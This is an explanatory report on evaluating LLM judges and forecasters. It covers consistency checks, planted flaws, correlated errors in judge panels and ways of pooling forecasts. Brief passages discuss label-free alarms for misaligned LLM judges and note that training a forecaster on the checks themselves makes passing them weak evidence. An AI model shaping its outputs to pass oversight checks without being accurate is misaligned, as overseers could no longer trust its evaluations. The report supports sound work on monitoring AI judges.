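| First delivery | Bettor collects | Bettor pays out | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | £1 | £1 | 15p |
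| 2028 | £1 | £1 | 15p |
| Neither year | nothing | nothing | 15p |

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. In 1937, Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster is safe from Dutch books exactly when some consistent set of probabilities fits all the forecasts.

The contradiction also shows how large the largest error must be at a minimum. The right probabilities for the first two forecasts must add up to the third, but these forecasts are 15 points off. Closing that gap by changing three numbers means moving at least one of them by 5 points or more, so at least one forecast is wrong by at least that much. The bettor's profit was also 5p per ticket. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) explain in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that the two figures match because the largest sure profit per £1 of tickets always equals the smallest possible value of the largest error.

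The test does not show which forecast is wrong. Spreading the correction evenly gives 35, 30 and 65 per cent. This lowers the average Brier score of the three forecasts by 0.0025 whatever happens, a tiny improvement. It can still make a single forecast worse, as 35 per cent for 2027 would be compared with the original 30 if the maker delivers in neither year.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 LLMs for the probabilities of 14 linked events about a share's return the next day, putting each question in a separate session. Across 100 combinations of share and date, the average sure profit from betting against a model's answers ranged from 0.2p per £1 for the most consistent model to 20p for the least. The more consistent models were usually more accurate, but the 15 models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Adding irrelevant details to the question could make a model's contradictions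 ten times as large. Andrews and Sarkar also point out that a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for example by being certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent.

Some contradictions are more informative than others. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten checks on forecasters built from eight LLMs and compared the size of the contradictions with Brier scores. A positive correlation means the less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

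| Check | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same question reworded, same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |

A forecaster who always says 50 per cent passes the first two checks without knowing anything, but fails the last because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may be part of why the last check works best. The correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and some probably arise because better models are better at most things.

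Paleka and colleagues also adjusted one model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. A newer method, described in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), seems to do better. The model rereads its reasoning on all the linked questions before revising the numbers, and the paper reports gains in both consistency and accuracy. Training for accuracy can also make a model more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained on the outcomes of its forecasts also contradicted itself less, although it had not been trained for consistency. Passing the checks is therefore weaker evidence when the seller has trained the forecaster on them.

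Current models pass the simple checks almost every time, so Potash (2026) used a harder one in *Latent Coherence*. Suppose a model estimates a 70 per cent chance that a news source is careful, and a 90 per cent chance that the source's claim is true if the source is careful and 40 per cent if not. The claim's probability should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75 per cent. If the model gives 60 per cent when asked for that probability directly, its estimates are inconsistent.

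The two most consistent of seven models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, contradicted themselves by 1.5 and 1.9 points on average. Potash built the questions to have exact answers, and so could compare consistency with accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average inconsistency, equivalent to roughly 8 points for a probability near 50 per cent. But within every model, questions with larger contradictions also tended to have larger errors, so a contradiction is a good reason to check an answer.

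Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average, but GLM's contradictions mostly depended on the wording, while Gemini's persisted across wordings. Averaging several answers would help with GLM but not much with Gemini.

The same logic applies to two judges who grade the same cases, since they cannot both be right where they disagree. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this to build an alarm that needs no labels and never goes off falsely. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), disagreements over 25 comparisons were enough to prove that the judges could not all be more than 46 per cent accurate on every type of verdict. The alarm provides no information about cases where the judges agree.

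### Planting cases

A tester who creates a case can know its answer. Suppose the engineer inserts 20 flaws into a copy of the hospital's software, and the scanner finds 16 of them along with 40 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the scanner found about 80 per cent of the real flaws, so there are about 50 in total and it missed about ten. If the planted flaws were easier to find, it missed more than that.

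A verdict that differs from the tester's answer on a planted case is an error, provided the tester's answer is correct. Planted cases serve as a labelled sample, but the tester wrote them rather than drawing them at random, so a good score is evidence only about the kinds of flaw the tester thought of.

Dev and colleagues planted violations in 16 records of AI agents at work, and edited another 16 to meet the rules. Of the four judges, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 violations and the others caught 14 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of the 16 acceptable records, and the others flagged one each. With only 16 violations, a score of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 41 to 89 per cent. A person had to correct 14 of the 16 planted violations, mainly because the LLM that wrote them had safety restrictions.

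The easiest test case to plant is a pair of identical answers, for which the right verdict is a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses "dark current", the term for the current a light sensor produces in darkness, to describe a judge's preference between identical texts. Llama-3.1-8B returned a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but picked a winner in all 80 pairs where both texts were empty or contained only spaces. This could matter in a pipeline, where a failed step may pass on a blank text.

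In their main study, Usami and colleagues gave judges 102 pairs of identical answers, as well as pairs in which a benchmark marks one answer as better. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B under two sets of instructions. The strict set told the model to be more reluctant to pick a winner.

| Instructions | Winners picked in 102 identical pairs | Better answer chosen (of 204) | Ties | Worse answer chosen |
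|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Strict | 0 | 120 | 67 | 16 |

With no failures in 102 pairs, the rule used earlier for citations puts the failure rate below about 3 per cent. But a judge that always declared a tie would also pass this test. The strict instructions made Qwen2.5-32B declare ties more often, so it chose fewer wrong answers but also missed many right ones. Whether that is better depends on how much worse a wrong choice is than a tie.

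Answers are more certain with computer code. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 small programming tasks, each with a correct program, an equivalent one written differently, and a faulty one, and checked the programs on every permitted input. Two of the judges, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, never preferred one correct program to another, and chose the correct program over the faulty one 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The tasks came from only eight simple templates, so these results are weak evidence about larger programs. On a further 485 benchmark tasks, a judge with strict instructions chose the better answer 80 per cent of the time overall, but only 38 per cent when the task was to follow precise instructions. The second figure is more useful to an officer who mainly needs that skill.

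### The risk in a single verdict

These tests measure a judge over many cases, but the officer may want to know which particular verdicts to check. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate this without labels for verdicts by panels of 5 to 17 LLM judges. They look for three warning signs: the panel as a whole is undecided, individual judges' probabilities are uncertain or differ from what the rest of the panel would predict, and the verdicts change when someone swaps the answers or rewords the instructions. They express each sign as a share between 0 and 1, according to how many other cases score no higher on it, and combine the three:

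risk = 1 − [(1 − u) × (1 − c) × (1 − s)]^(1/3)

In one case the three signs were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754. The risk was 1 − (0.159 × 0.222 × 0.246)^(1/3), or 0.79, and the panel's verdict was wrong. In another case, all the judges agreed on the wrong answer, but their preference was unusually sensitive to changes in the conditions, which raised the risk to 0.97.

On Chatbot Arena votes, the panel's majority was wrong 34 per cent of the time, but only 20 per cent in the half of cases with the lowest risk scores. On MMLU, where Ba and colleagues had only the first two signs, the error rate fell from 23 to 6 per cent. The score was modestly better than simpler methods. Given one wrong and one right verdict, it rated the wrong one riskier 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67 per cent for the best simple measure of the panel's uncertainty.

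The engineer can use the score to choose which reports to test first, but it is not an error rate. Across the five benchmarks, the error rate in the low-risk half ranged from 6 to 24 per cent, and it was impossible to tell which figure applied without labels. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict if the judges share a bias.

### A claim to establish trust without labels

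de Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, goes further and presents an algorithm that is supposed to establish whether a judge is trustworthy without any labelled cases. It borrows from cryptography, where one party can convince another that they know a secret by answering random challenges.

The algorithm needs a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as whether a reply is in the right language. For each case, the judge gives a label and produces a different case that it presents as similar. A verifier then randomly chooses to check either that the parts of the new case match the parts of the original on each criterion, or that the two cases get the same list of answers overall. A judge that fails the check fails on that case. De Wynter argues that a judge without the relevant knowledge passes each round with probability 1/4, so it passes three rounds with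 probability 1/64.

The main test used 515 pairs of prompts and chatbot replies in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. GPT-4.1 was both judge and verifier. With the right rubric, it passed the challenges on about 87 per cent of cases, and its labels matched human annotators' labels 76 per cent of the time. With a rubric for a different task, it passed on about 1 per cent of cases, and its labels matched about half the time. So the algorithm can distinguish a judge applying the intended criteria from one that is not.

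Several of its assumptions are doubtful for most uses:

- *The rubric determines the right label.* This is reasonable for a checklist about format and language. It is much less so for whether a software flaw is real or a paper is important, and de Wynter acknowledges that the algorithm is only as good as its rubric.
- *The verifier applies the criteria correctly.* If the verifier is the same model as the judge, the two may misread a criterion in the same way.
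- *A judge without knowledge fails three rounds in four.* A judge that could always pass one of the two challenges would survive half the rounds, and 1 in 8 rather than 1 in 64 would survive three.
- *The judge bluffs exactly when its label is wrong.* The theorem about the accuracy of the final labels needs this, but a judge can be sincerely mistaken.

In one of the paper's experiments, a decision tree (a simple program that classifies cases by a series of yes-or-no questions) passed the challenges on all 498 test strings of ones and zeros but labelled only 62 per cent of them correctly. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The challenges compare the two cases' criteria but never check the label, so a judge can pass them while combining the criteria wrongly.

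The West Frisian test also used labels, since de Wynter first chose the prompts that worked best on cases with known answers. The officer could use the algorithm to reject a judge that cannot follow the hospital's rubric. But the engineer would still have to test some reports to find out how often the remaining judges are right.

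## Counting agreement among several judges

A judge will still make mistakes however well the officer tests it. A common remedy is to ask several judges and follow the majority. But if the models used as judges tend to make the same mistakes, nine verdicts that a flaw is real may be little more evidence than one.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet proved the first result about agreement among several judges. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, he assumed that a question has two possible answers, that every judge has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the judges' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

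Suppose each of three judges is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time.

Now suppose one report in ten cites an outdated security notice that misleads every judge. On the remaining reports, each judge is right eight times in nine, independently of the other judges, so each is still right 80 per cent of the time overall.

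| Number of judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one report in ten misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Very many | Close to 100% | Close to 90% |

A unanimous verdict is also much less reliable. If nine such judges made independent errors and half the reports were real, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in 260,000 times. With the misleading notices, all nine are right on 31 per cent of reports and all nine are wrong on 10 per cent, so a unanimous verdict is right only 76 per cent of the time, less often than a single judge's verdict.

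The judges in this example never communicate. Secret voting stops one judge's vote from influencing another's, but the same evidence, training or distractions can still lead judges to the same mistake. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is the normal situation in courtrooms and on many expert panels.

Considering only cases with the same evidence does not rescue the theorem, as Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems*. Among reports that cite the outdated notice, the judges' verdicts are independent, but the judges are no longer right more than half the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a weaker theorem for judges who face easy cases more often than equally misleading ones. Larger groups of such judges are still more reliable, but their reliability doesn't approach certainty.

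Copying can do similar damage. Suppose each judge is right 80 per cent of the time when judging alone, but sometimes follows an opinion leader instead. If the judges follow the leader more than 37.5 per cent of the time, fewer than half of them will be right when the leader is wrong (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5), so a large group's majority verdict is only as reliable as the leader's.

### The effective number of judges

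The *error correlation* between two judges measures how much more often they are wrong together than chance would predict. For two judges with the same error rate e,

error correlation = (share of cases both get wrong − e²) / (e × (1 − e))

In the example, any two judges are both wrong on 11.1 per cent of reports, while independent judges would both be wrong on 4 per cent. The error correlation is (0.111 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.44.

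The *effective number of judges* is how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. If each judge's error has variance v and each pair has error correlation r, the average error of k judges has variance v × (1 + (k − 1) × r)/k. The average error of m independent judges has variance v/m. Setting these equal gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.44, the effective number is about 2. As more judges are added, it approaches 1/r, here about 2.3, so even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones. The formula describes noise in the panel's average vote, not the panel's accuracy, which also depends on how good the judges are and which cases they get wrong.

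### Nine models worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine LLMs from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those people disagreed on most.

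The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, no panel, however large, could be worth more than 2.6. Five models were already worth 1.96 on average.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model, Qwen3-32B. To find out how independent judges would have done, Kohli measured each model's pattern of errors at three levels of difficulty, then simulated votes in which each model made its usual errors independently of the others. The simulated panel was right about 94 per cent of the time.

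All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them (90.9 per cent). If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02 per cent of their unanimous answers would have been wrong, rather than 9.1 per cent. When eight models agreed and one did not, the majority was right 78.7 per cent of the time.

Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where models choose the better of two answers.

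| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single model's accuracy | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Rewording the instructions hardly changed the effective number. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

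Some of the correlation may come from errors in the ground truth. If the most common human answer is wrong, nine good models will all be marked wrong. All nine models missed 51 of the MNLI pairs, and 36 of these were in the third of pairs on which people disagreed most. But this cannot be the main explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed right answers.

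People seem to make more varied mistakes. Kohli drew ten human labels for each item and found that they were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset. This comparison favors people, because the ground truth was the majority view of the same hundred people, so any mistake most of them shared counted as the right answer. Drawing the labels at random also hid any habits of individual people.

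A larger study found almost the same correlation between models. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, with three prompts each, whether product descriptions supported claims about the products, such as their colour. The 21 resulting judges had an average error correlation of 0.36 and were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models, so new prompts added less independent information than new models did.

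### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

A majority vote counts a poor judge as much as a good one. Weighting judges by accuracy normally requires known correct answers, but in 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each judge's error rates from the verdicts alone.

Suppose judges A, B and C give verdicts on 50 reports. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that half the flaws are real and that each judge is equally accurate on real flaws and false alarms. The full method estimates the base rate, and each judge's sensitivity and specificity, separately. For yes-or-no verdicts, *SkillAggregation* (2024) sets out a version that alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the judges' accuracy:

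1. Start by treating the majority as right. A disagrees with it on 6 of the 50 reports, B on 7 and C on 15, so their estimated accuracies are 88, 86 and 70 per cent.
2. Use these accuracies to work out how likely each majority is to be right. When A disagrees alone, either A is right and the others are wrong (0.88 × 0.14 × 0.30 = 0.037), or A is wrong and the others are right (0.12 × 0.86 × 0.70 = 0.072). The majority is therefore right with probability 0.072/(0.037 + 0.072), or 66 per cent.
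3. Recalculate the accuracies, giving each verdict partial credit according to these probabilities. A, B and C now score 86, 84 and 63 per cent.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing. They settle at 90, 80 and 60 per cent.

| Who disagrees | Reports | Chance the majority is right, first round | Chance the majority is right, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22 | 99% | 98% |
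| C alone | 15 | 95% | 96% |
| B alone | 7 | 74% | 77% |
| A alone | 6 | 66% | 40% |

The method ends up choosing A's verdict over that of the other two, because the judges' accuracy can be estimated from how often they agree. If A is right 90 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent, and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of reports, and they do agree on 37 of the 50. The agreement rates for the other two pairs also fit. Accuracies of 10, 20 and 40 per cent for A, B and C would fit equally well, so the officer has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance. The procedure can also settle on estimates that are better than similar ones but not the best overall, as *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) notes.

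### How shared errors mislead the method

The method's key assumption, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), is that the judges' verdicts are independent once the right answer is fixed. This assumption fails if B and C are the same model sold under two names. Suppose A is right 90 per cent of the time, and B and C are right 70 per cent of the time. B and C always agree with each other, and A agrees with each of them on 66 per cent of reports. The accuracies that best fit these agreement rates are 100 per cent for B and C and 66 per cent for A, so the method ranks the most accurate judge last because it disagrees with the duplicates.

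Dawid–Skene does better than the majority vote on some real panels and worse on others. On Kohli's MNLI pairs, it was right 70.7 per cent of the time, slightly less than the majority vote, while on AlphaNLI it was 0.8 points better. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) found that it scored 55 per cent on a dataset of paired answers, compared with 70 per cent for the majority vote, but 71 per cent on a set of summaries, compared with 60 per cent. Without labels, a user could not have known which method would do better.

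Knowing every judge's exact error rates would not solve the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example in which judges 1 and 3 are similar and usually agree. In one case, judge 1 votes no and judges 2 and 3 vote yes. Multiplying the judges' error rates as if they voted independently gives a 96.8 per cent chance that the answer is yes. But this combination of votes is 25 times as common when the answer is no, so the true chance of yes is 3.8 per cent. The example is extreme, and this combination is rare whichever answer is correct.

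### Methods that allow for dependence

Balasubramanian and colleagues replace the independence assumption with an Ising model, which gives each pair of judges its own tendency to vote alike or differently. In the most flexible version, this tendency can depend on the right answer. They tested the model with six LLM judges and fitted it without labels.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Most flexible Ising model |
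|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Zhao and colleagues' method, CARE, tries to identify hidden influences that several judges share, such as a preference for long answers, and separate them from quality. Its largest reported improvement is a 26.8 per cent reduction in error compared with a majority vote. On the same dataset, a plain average of the judges' scores also did much better than the majority vote, and CARE's error was only about 9 per cent lower than the average's. CARE has two versions, which scored 54 and 70 per cent on one set of comparisons, so a user without labels could choose the wrong one.

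CARE normally assumes that the strongest influence the judges share is quality. If length influences all of them more than quality does, CARE will treat length as quality. A small set of human labels can guard against this. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also estimates judges' reliability without labels, using comparisons between pairs of answers, and its method beat plain averaging. The method gives a judge less weight if its preferences don't fit a single ranking well, for example because it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

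Kohli is more pessimistic about clever weighting. Even when he used the right answers to set the weights, the stable methods he tried closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. He did not test CARE or the Ising models, so the results do not contradict each other. But weighting can only choose among the answers the judges give. On 29 of Kohli's MNLI pairs, all nine models gave the same wrong answer, so no set of weights would have changed it.

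### The case for panels

A panel usually beats the average judge, even if it does not beat the best one. Kohli's nine models averaged 67.5 per cent accuracy on MNLI, and the panel scored 4.5 points higher. Finding the best model requires labels, and the best one changed with the task, from Qwen3-32B on MNLI to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Pat Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that panels of smaller, varied models did better than a single large judge on six datasets.

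Panels also reduce the effect of individual judges' quirks. If one judge in nine unusually favors long reports, that preference can change a yes-or-no verdict only when the other eight are split four to four.

In Scarinci and colleagues' study, the panel scored 95.2 per cent, while the individual judges scored between 76 and 92.1 per cent. However, the scoring favoured the panel. In 89 per cent of cases, the panel's majority matched the label that the product's generator had intended, and the researchers accepted that label without a human check. A later audit suggests that these labels were wrong in about 2 per cent of all cases. Scoring those cases correctly would lower the panel to about 93 per cent. If the best judge had answered half of them correctly, its score would stay at about 92 per cent, and the panel's lead would shrink from 3 points to about 1.

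The amount of agreement helps in deciding what to check. An expert examined 100 of the unanimous verdicts in that study and overturned none, which puts their error rate below about 3 per cent. When fewer than half of the judges backed the winning answer, it was right only 65 per cent of the time. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9 per cent of the time on the sentence pairs that Kohli chose, which are less clear-cut than product descriptions, so the officer should not assume that either error rate applies to software flaws.

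For a fixed budget, using different models works better than using different prompts. In the same study, three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8 per cent, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9 per cent.

### Looking for dependence

An officer who has labels can check directly whether a second judge repeats the first one's mistakes. The hospital's judge passed 90 of the engineer's 100 real flaws and 30 of the 100 false alarms. Suppose a second judge passes 86 of those 90 and 24 of those 30. Its pass multiplies the odds that a reported flaw is real by (86/90)/(24/30), or about 1.2. If a tenth of all reports are real, a report that both judges pass has a 28 per cent chance of being real. With two independent judges that each had the first judge's error rates, the chance would be 50 per cent.

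Often the officer sees only verdicts and has to look for signs that the judges share their errors.

Judges may share training, and two products may even run on the same underlying model. The officer can ask the suppliers whether they do. Different brands are only weak evidence of independence. In Kohli's study, the three pairs of models with the highest error correlations all came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93.

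*Shared sources.* When several judges cite the same web page, their agreement is closer to one judgment than to several. The same applies to the American and British agencies that vouched for December's encryption threat, unless the British worked out the finding again independently.

Good judges often agree because they are both right, so agreement on correct answers reveals little about whether they are independent. Agreement on an unusual mistake is more informative. If two independent judges each cite a non-existent security notice in 1 per cent of reports, both would do so on the same report about once in 10,000 reports. Five such coincidences in 1,000 reports would be strong evidence of a common cause. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 LLMs and found that, on some benchmarks, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.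 With four answers to choose from, models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

The officer can also compare agreement rates with what independence predicts, a check that Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend before choosing a method. This takes at least four judges, because with three there are as many unknown accuracies as agreement rates, and some set of accuracies will usually fit. Suppose a fourth judge, D, with 80 per cent accuracy, joins A and the duplicates B and C. The agreement rates among A, B and D give the correct accuracies of 90, 70 and 80 per cent, and those among A, C and D give 70 per cent for C. If B and C were independent, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of reports, but they agree on all of them.

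This check cannot find a mistake that every judge makes. For that, the officer needs cases with known answers, such as planted flaws.

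## Combining forecasts whose reasoning is hidden

Suppose the hospital's security officer asks three forecasters how likely the infusion pump maker is to deliver the new encryption by the end of 2028. They answer 70, 80 and 90 per cent and give no reasons. The officer needs one number to plan with.

The plain average of forecasts of 70, 80 and 90 per cent is 80 per cent. Another method is to average the *log-odds*, the natural logarithms of the odds. The three odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, 0.8/0.2 = 4 and 0.9/0.1 = 9. Their logarithms are 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20, which average 1.48. Converting back gives odds of e^1.48 = 4.38, or a probability of 4.38/5.38 = 81 per cent.

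Suppose all three forecasters started at 50 per cent, where the odds are 1, and each found a different piece of evidence. The first forecaster's evidence multiplied the odds by 2.33, the second's by 4 and the third's by 9. Someone who had all three pieces would reach odds of 2.33 × 4 × 9 = 84, or about 99 per cent.

Either answer could be right, depending on how much evidence the forecasters share, and the officer cannot tell that from the three numbers alone. If the forecasters all read the same press release and interpreted it differently, they have one piece of evidence between them, and about 80 per cent is sensible. If one spoke to the chip supplier, another read the regulator's filings and the third studied the maker's past deadlines, the answer should be much closer to 99 per cent.

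The starting point matters too. In general, for separate evidence,

combined odds = starting odds × (first forecaster's odds / starting odds) × (second's / starting odds) × (third's / starting odds)

If makers meet such deadlines 80 per cent of the time, the starting odds are 4 and the combined odds are 4 × 0.58 × 1 × 2.25 = 5.25, or 84 per cent. In that case, the forecaster who said 80 has found nothing that changes the odds, and the one who said 70 has found evidence that lowers them.

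Multiplying the odds is exact only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is fixed. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts have each seen one flip and forecast tomorrow's. An expert who saw heads gives heads a probability of 2/3. If both saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different flips and both were heads, it is 3/4. Multiplying the odds would give 2 × 2 = 4 to 1, or a probability of 4/5. This is too high because both flips are evidence about the same hidden bias, so they are not independent even once tomorrow's outcome is fixed.

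### Averages and medians

An average requires nothing but the forecasts, and it comes with a guarantee. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, cite an identity that Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in 1994:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the forecasters − average squared distance between each forecast and the average

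If the pump maker delivers on time, the three squared errors are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.0467. The forecasts' average squared distance from their mean of 80 per cent is 0.0067. Subtracting this leaves 0.04, the squared error of an 80 per cent forecast. Because squared distances are never negative, the averaged forecast can never score worse than its members' average score, though it can score worse than the best of them.

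*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) repeats critics' objection that the identity doesn't show that a more varied panel is more accurate, because nobody can change one term while holding the others fixed. If the middle forecaster had said 20 per cent instead of 80, the spread would be 13 times as large, but the average would fall to 60 per cent and its squared error would rise from 0.04 to 0.16.

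The median is less sensitive than the average to a single bad number. If the third forecaster types 9 instead of 90, the average drops from 80 to 53 per cent and the median only from 80 to 70. The median also avoids a bias near the ends of the scale. When the evidence supports 99 per cent, a forecaster's error can raise the forecast by at most one point but can lower it by many, so the average tends to land too close to 50. However, the median ignores how far away the other forecasts are, even when one of them comes from the only forecaster with relevant knowledge.

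### Averaging log-odds

Log-odds pooling gives more influence to forecasts near 0 or 100 per cent than plain averaging does. Suppose an outsider says 20 per cent and an employee of the pump maker says 1 per cent. The plain average is 10.5 per cent, and log-odds pooling gives 4.8 per cent. If the employee instead makes the much stronger claim of 0.01 per cent, the plain average only falls to 10.0 per cent, while the log-odds result falls to 0.5 per cent.

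This helps if the employee has seen a cancelled contract and hurts if the employee is careless. A single forecast of exactly 0 would make the pooled forecast 0, whatever everyone else said. People who use the rule therefore usually limit how extreme an individual forecast can be, and the choice of limit can matter as much as the choice of rule.

### Pushing the result away from the middle

Extremising is a compromise between averaging the evidence and adding it up. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

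new probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which multiplies the log-odds by a. With a = 2, an average of 80 per cent becomes 94 per cent. For the three forecasters' pooled log-odds, a = 1 gives the original 81 per cent and a = 3 gives the 99 per cent for fully separate evidence, so a acts as a guess about overlap.

Their first reason is the bias near the ends of the scale. The second is that sensible forecasters avoid extreme probabilities because they know they are missing information. Someone with one strong piece of evidence may say 60 per cent, since the rest of the evidence could point the other way. If many people say 60 for different reasons, the group can justifiably be much more confident than any one member. Extremising also improved medians, which the first reason cannot explain. But Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best value of a was below 1, presumably because the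 forecasters were already far too confident.

The direction of the push should depend on the starting point. Suppose delays of a certain kind happen 5 per cent of the time, and a large panel's pooled forecast for one of them is 20 per cent. Pushing away from 50 per cent would lower the forecast. But if the panel members each began at 5 per cent and moved up because of separate evidence, the combined forecast should be higher than 20. The version that allows for this is

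new log-odds = base-rate log-odds + a × (pooled log-odds − base-rate log-odds)

With a = 1.73, it gives 44 per cent, while pushing away from 50 gives 8.

The factor of 1.73 comes from Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden. They assumed that each extra forecaster adds less information than the one before, and found that the factor with the best worst-case performance approaches the square root of 3 in large groups. They were considering estimates of quantities, but Sevilla (2021) applied their result to log-odds on 899 resolved Metaculus questions in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*. The table gives the Brier scores.

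| Rule | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Log-odds pooling | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Log-odds, pushed away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Log-odds, pushed away from the base rate of 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

Sevilla calculated the 36 per cent from the outcomes of the same questions, which makes the last row look better than it should. The method in the fourth row did not use those outcomes. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved every rule by about 0.015, roughly twice the gain from replacing the average with log-odds pooling. A reader comparing two published aggregates should therefore probably check how old the forecasts are before checking which formula combined them.

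Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, also combine log-odds with a single adjustable factor, which they tested on forecasts from over 1,300 experts. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that when forecasters hold different amounts of information, making the average forecast slightly more extreme is more likely to help than to harm, but can still harm. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) develops a method that can move the average either away from the base rate or towards it. In the version published in 2022, the method moved the average towards the base rate in 18 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the data, and did so more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

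### Weights from past performance

An officer who has the forecasters' records can give more weight to the better forecasters. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the three forecasts combine to 0.2 × 70 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.5 × 90 = 83 per cent. But the weights are hard to estimate. Detecting even a large difference in skill takes hundreds of resolved questions, so weights based on 30 questions mostly reflect luck. This is the main reason equal weights are hard to beat.

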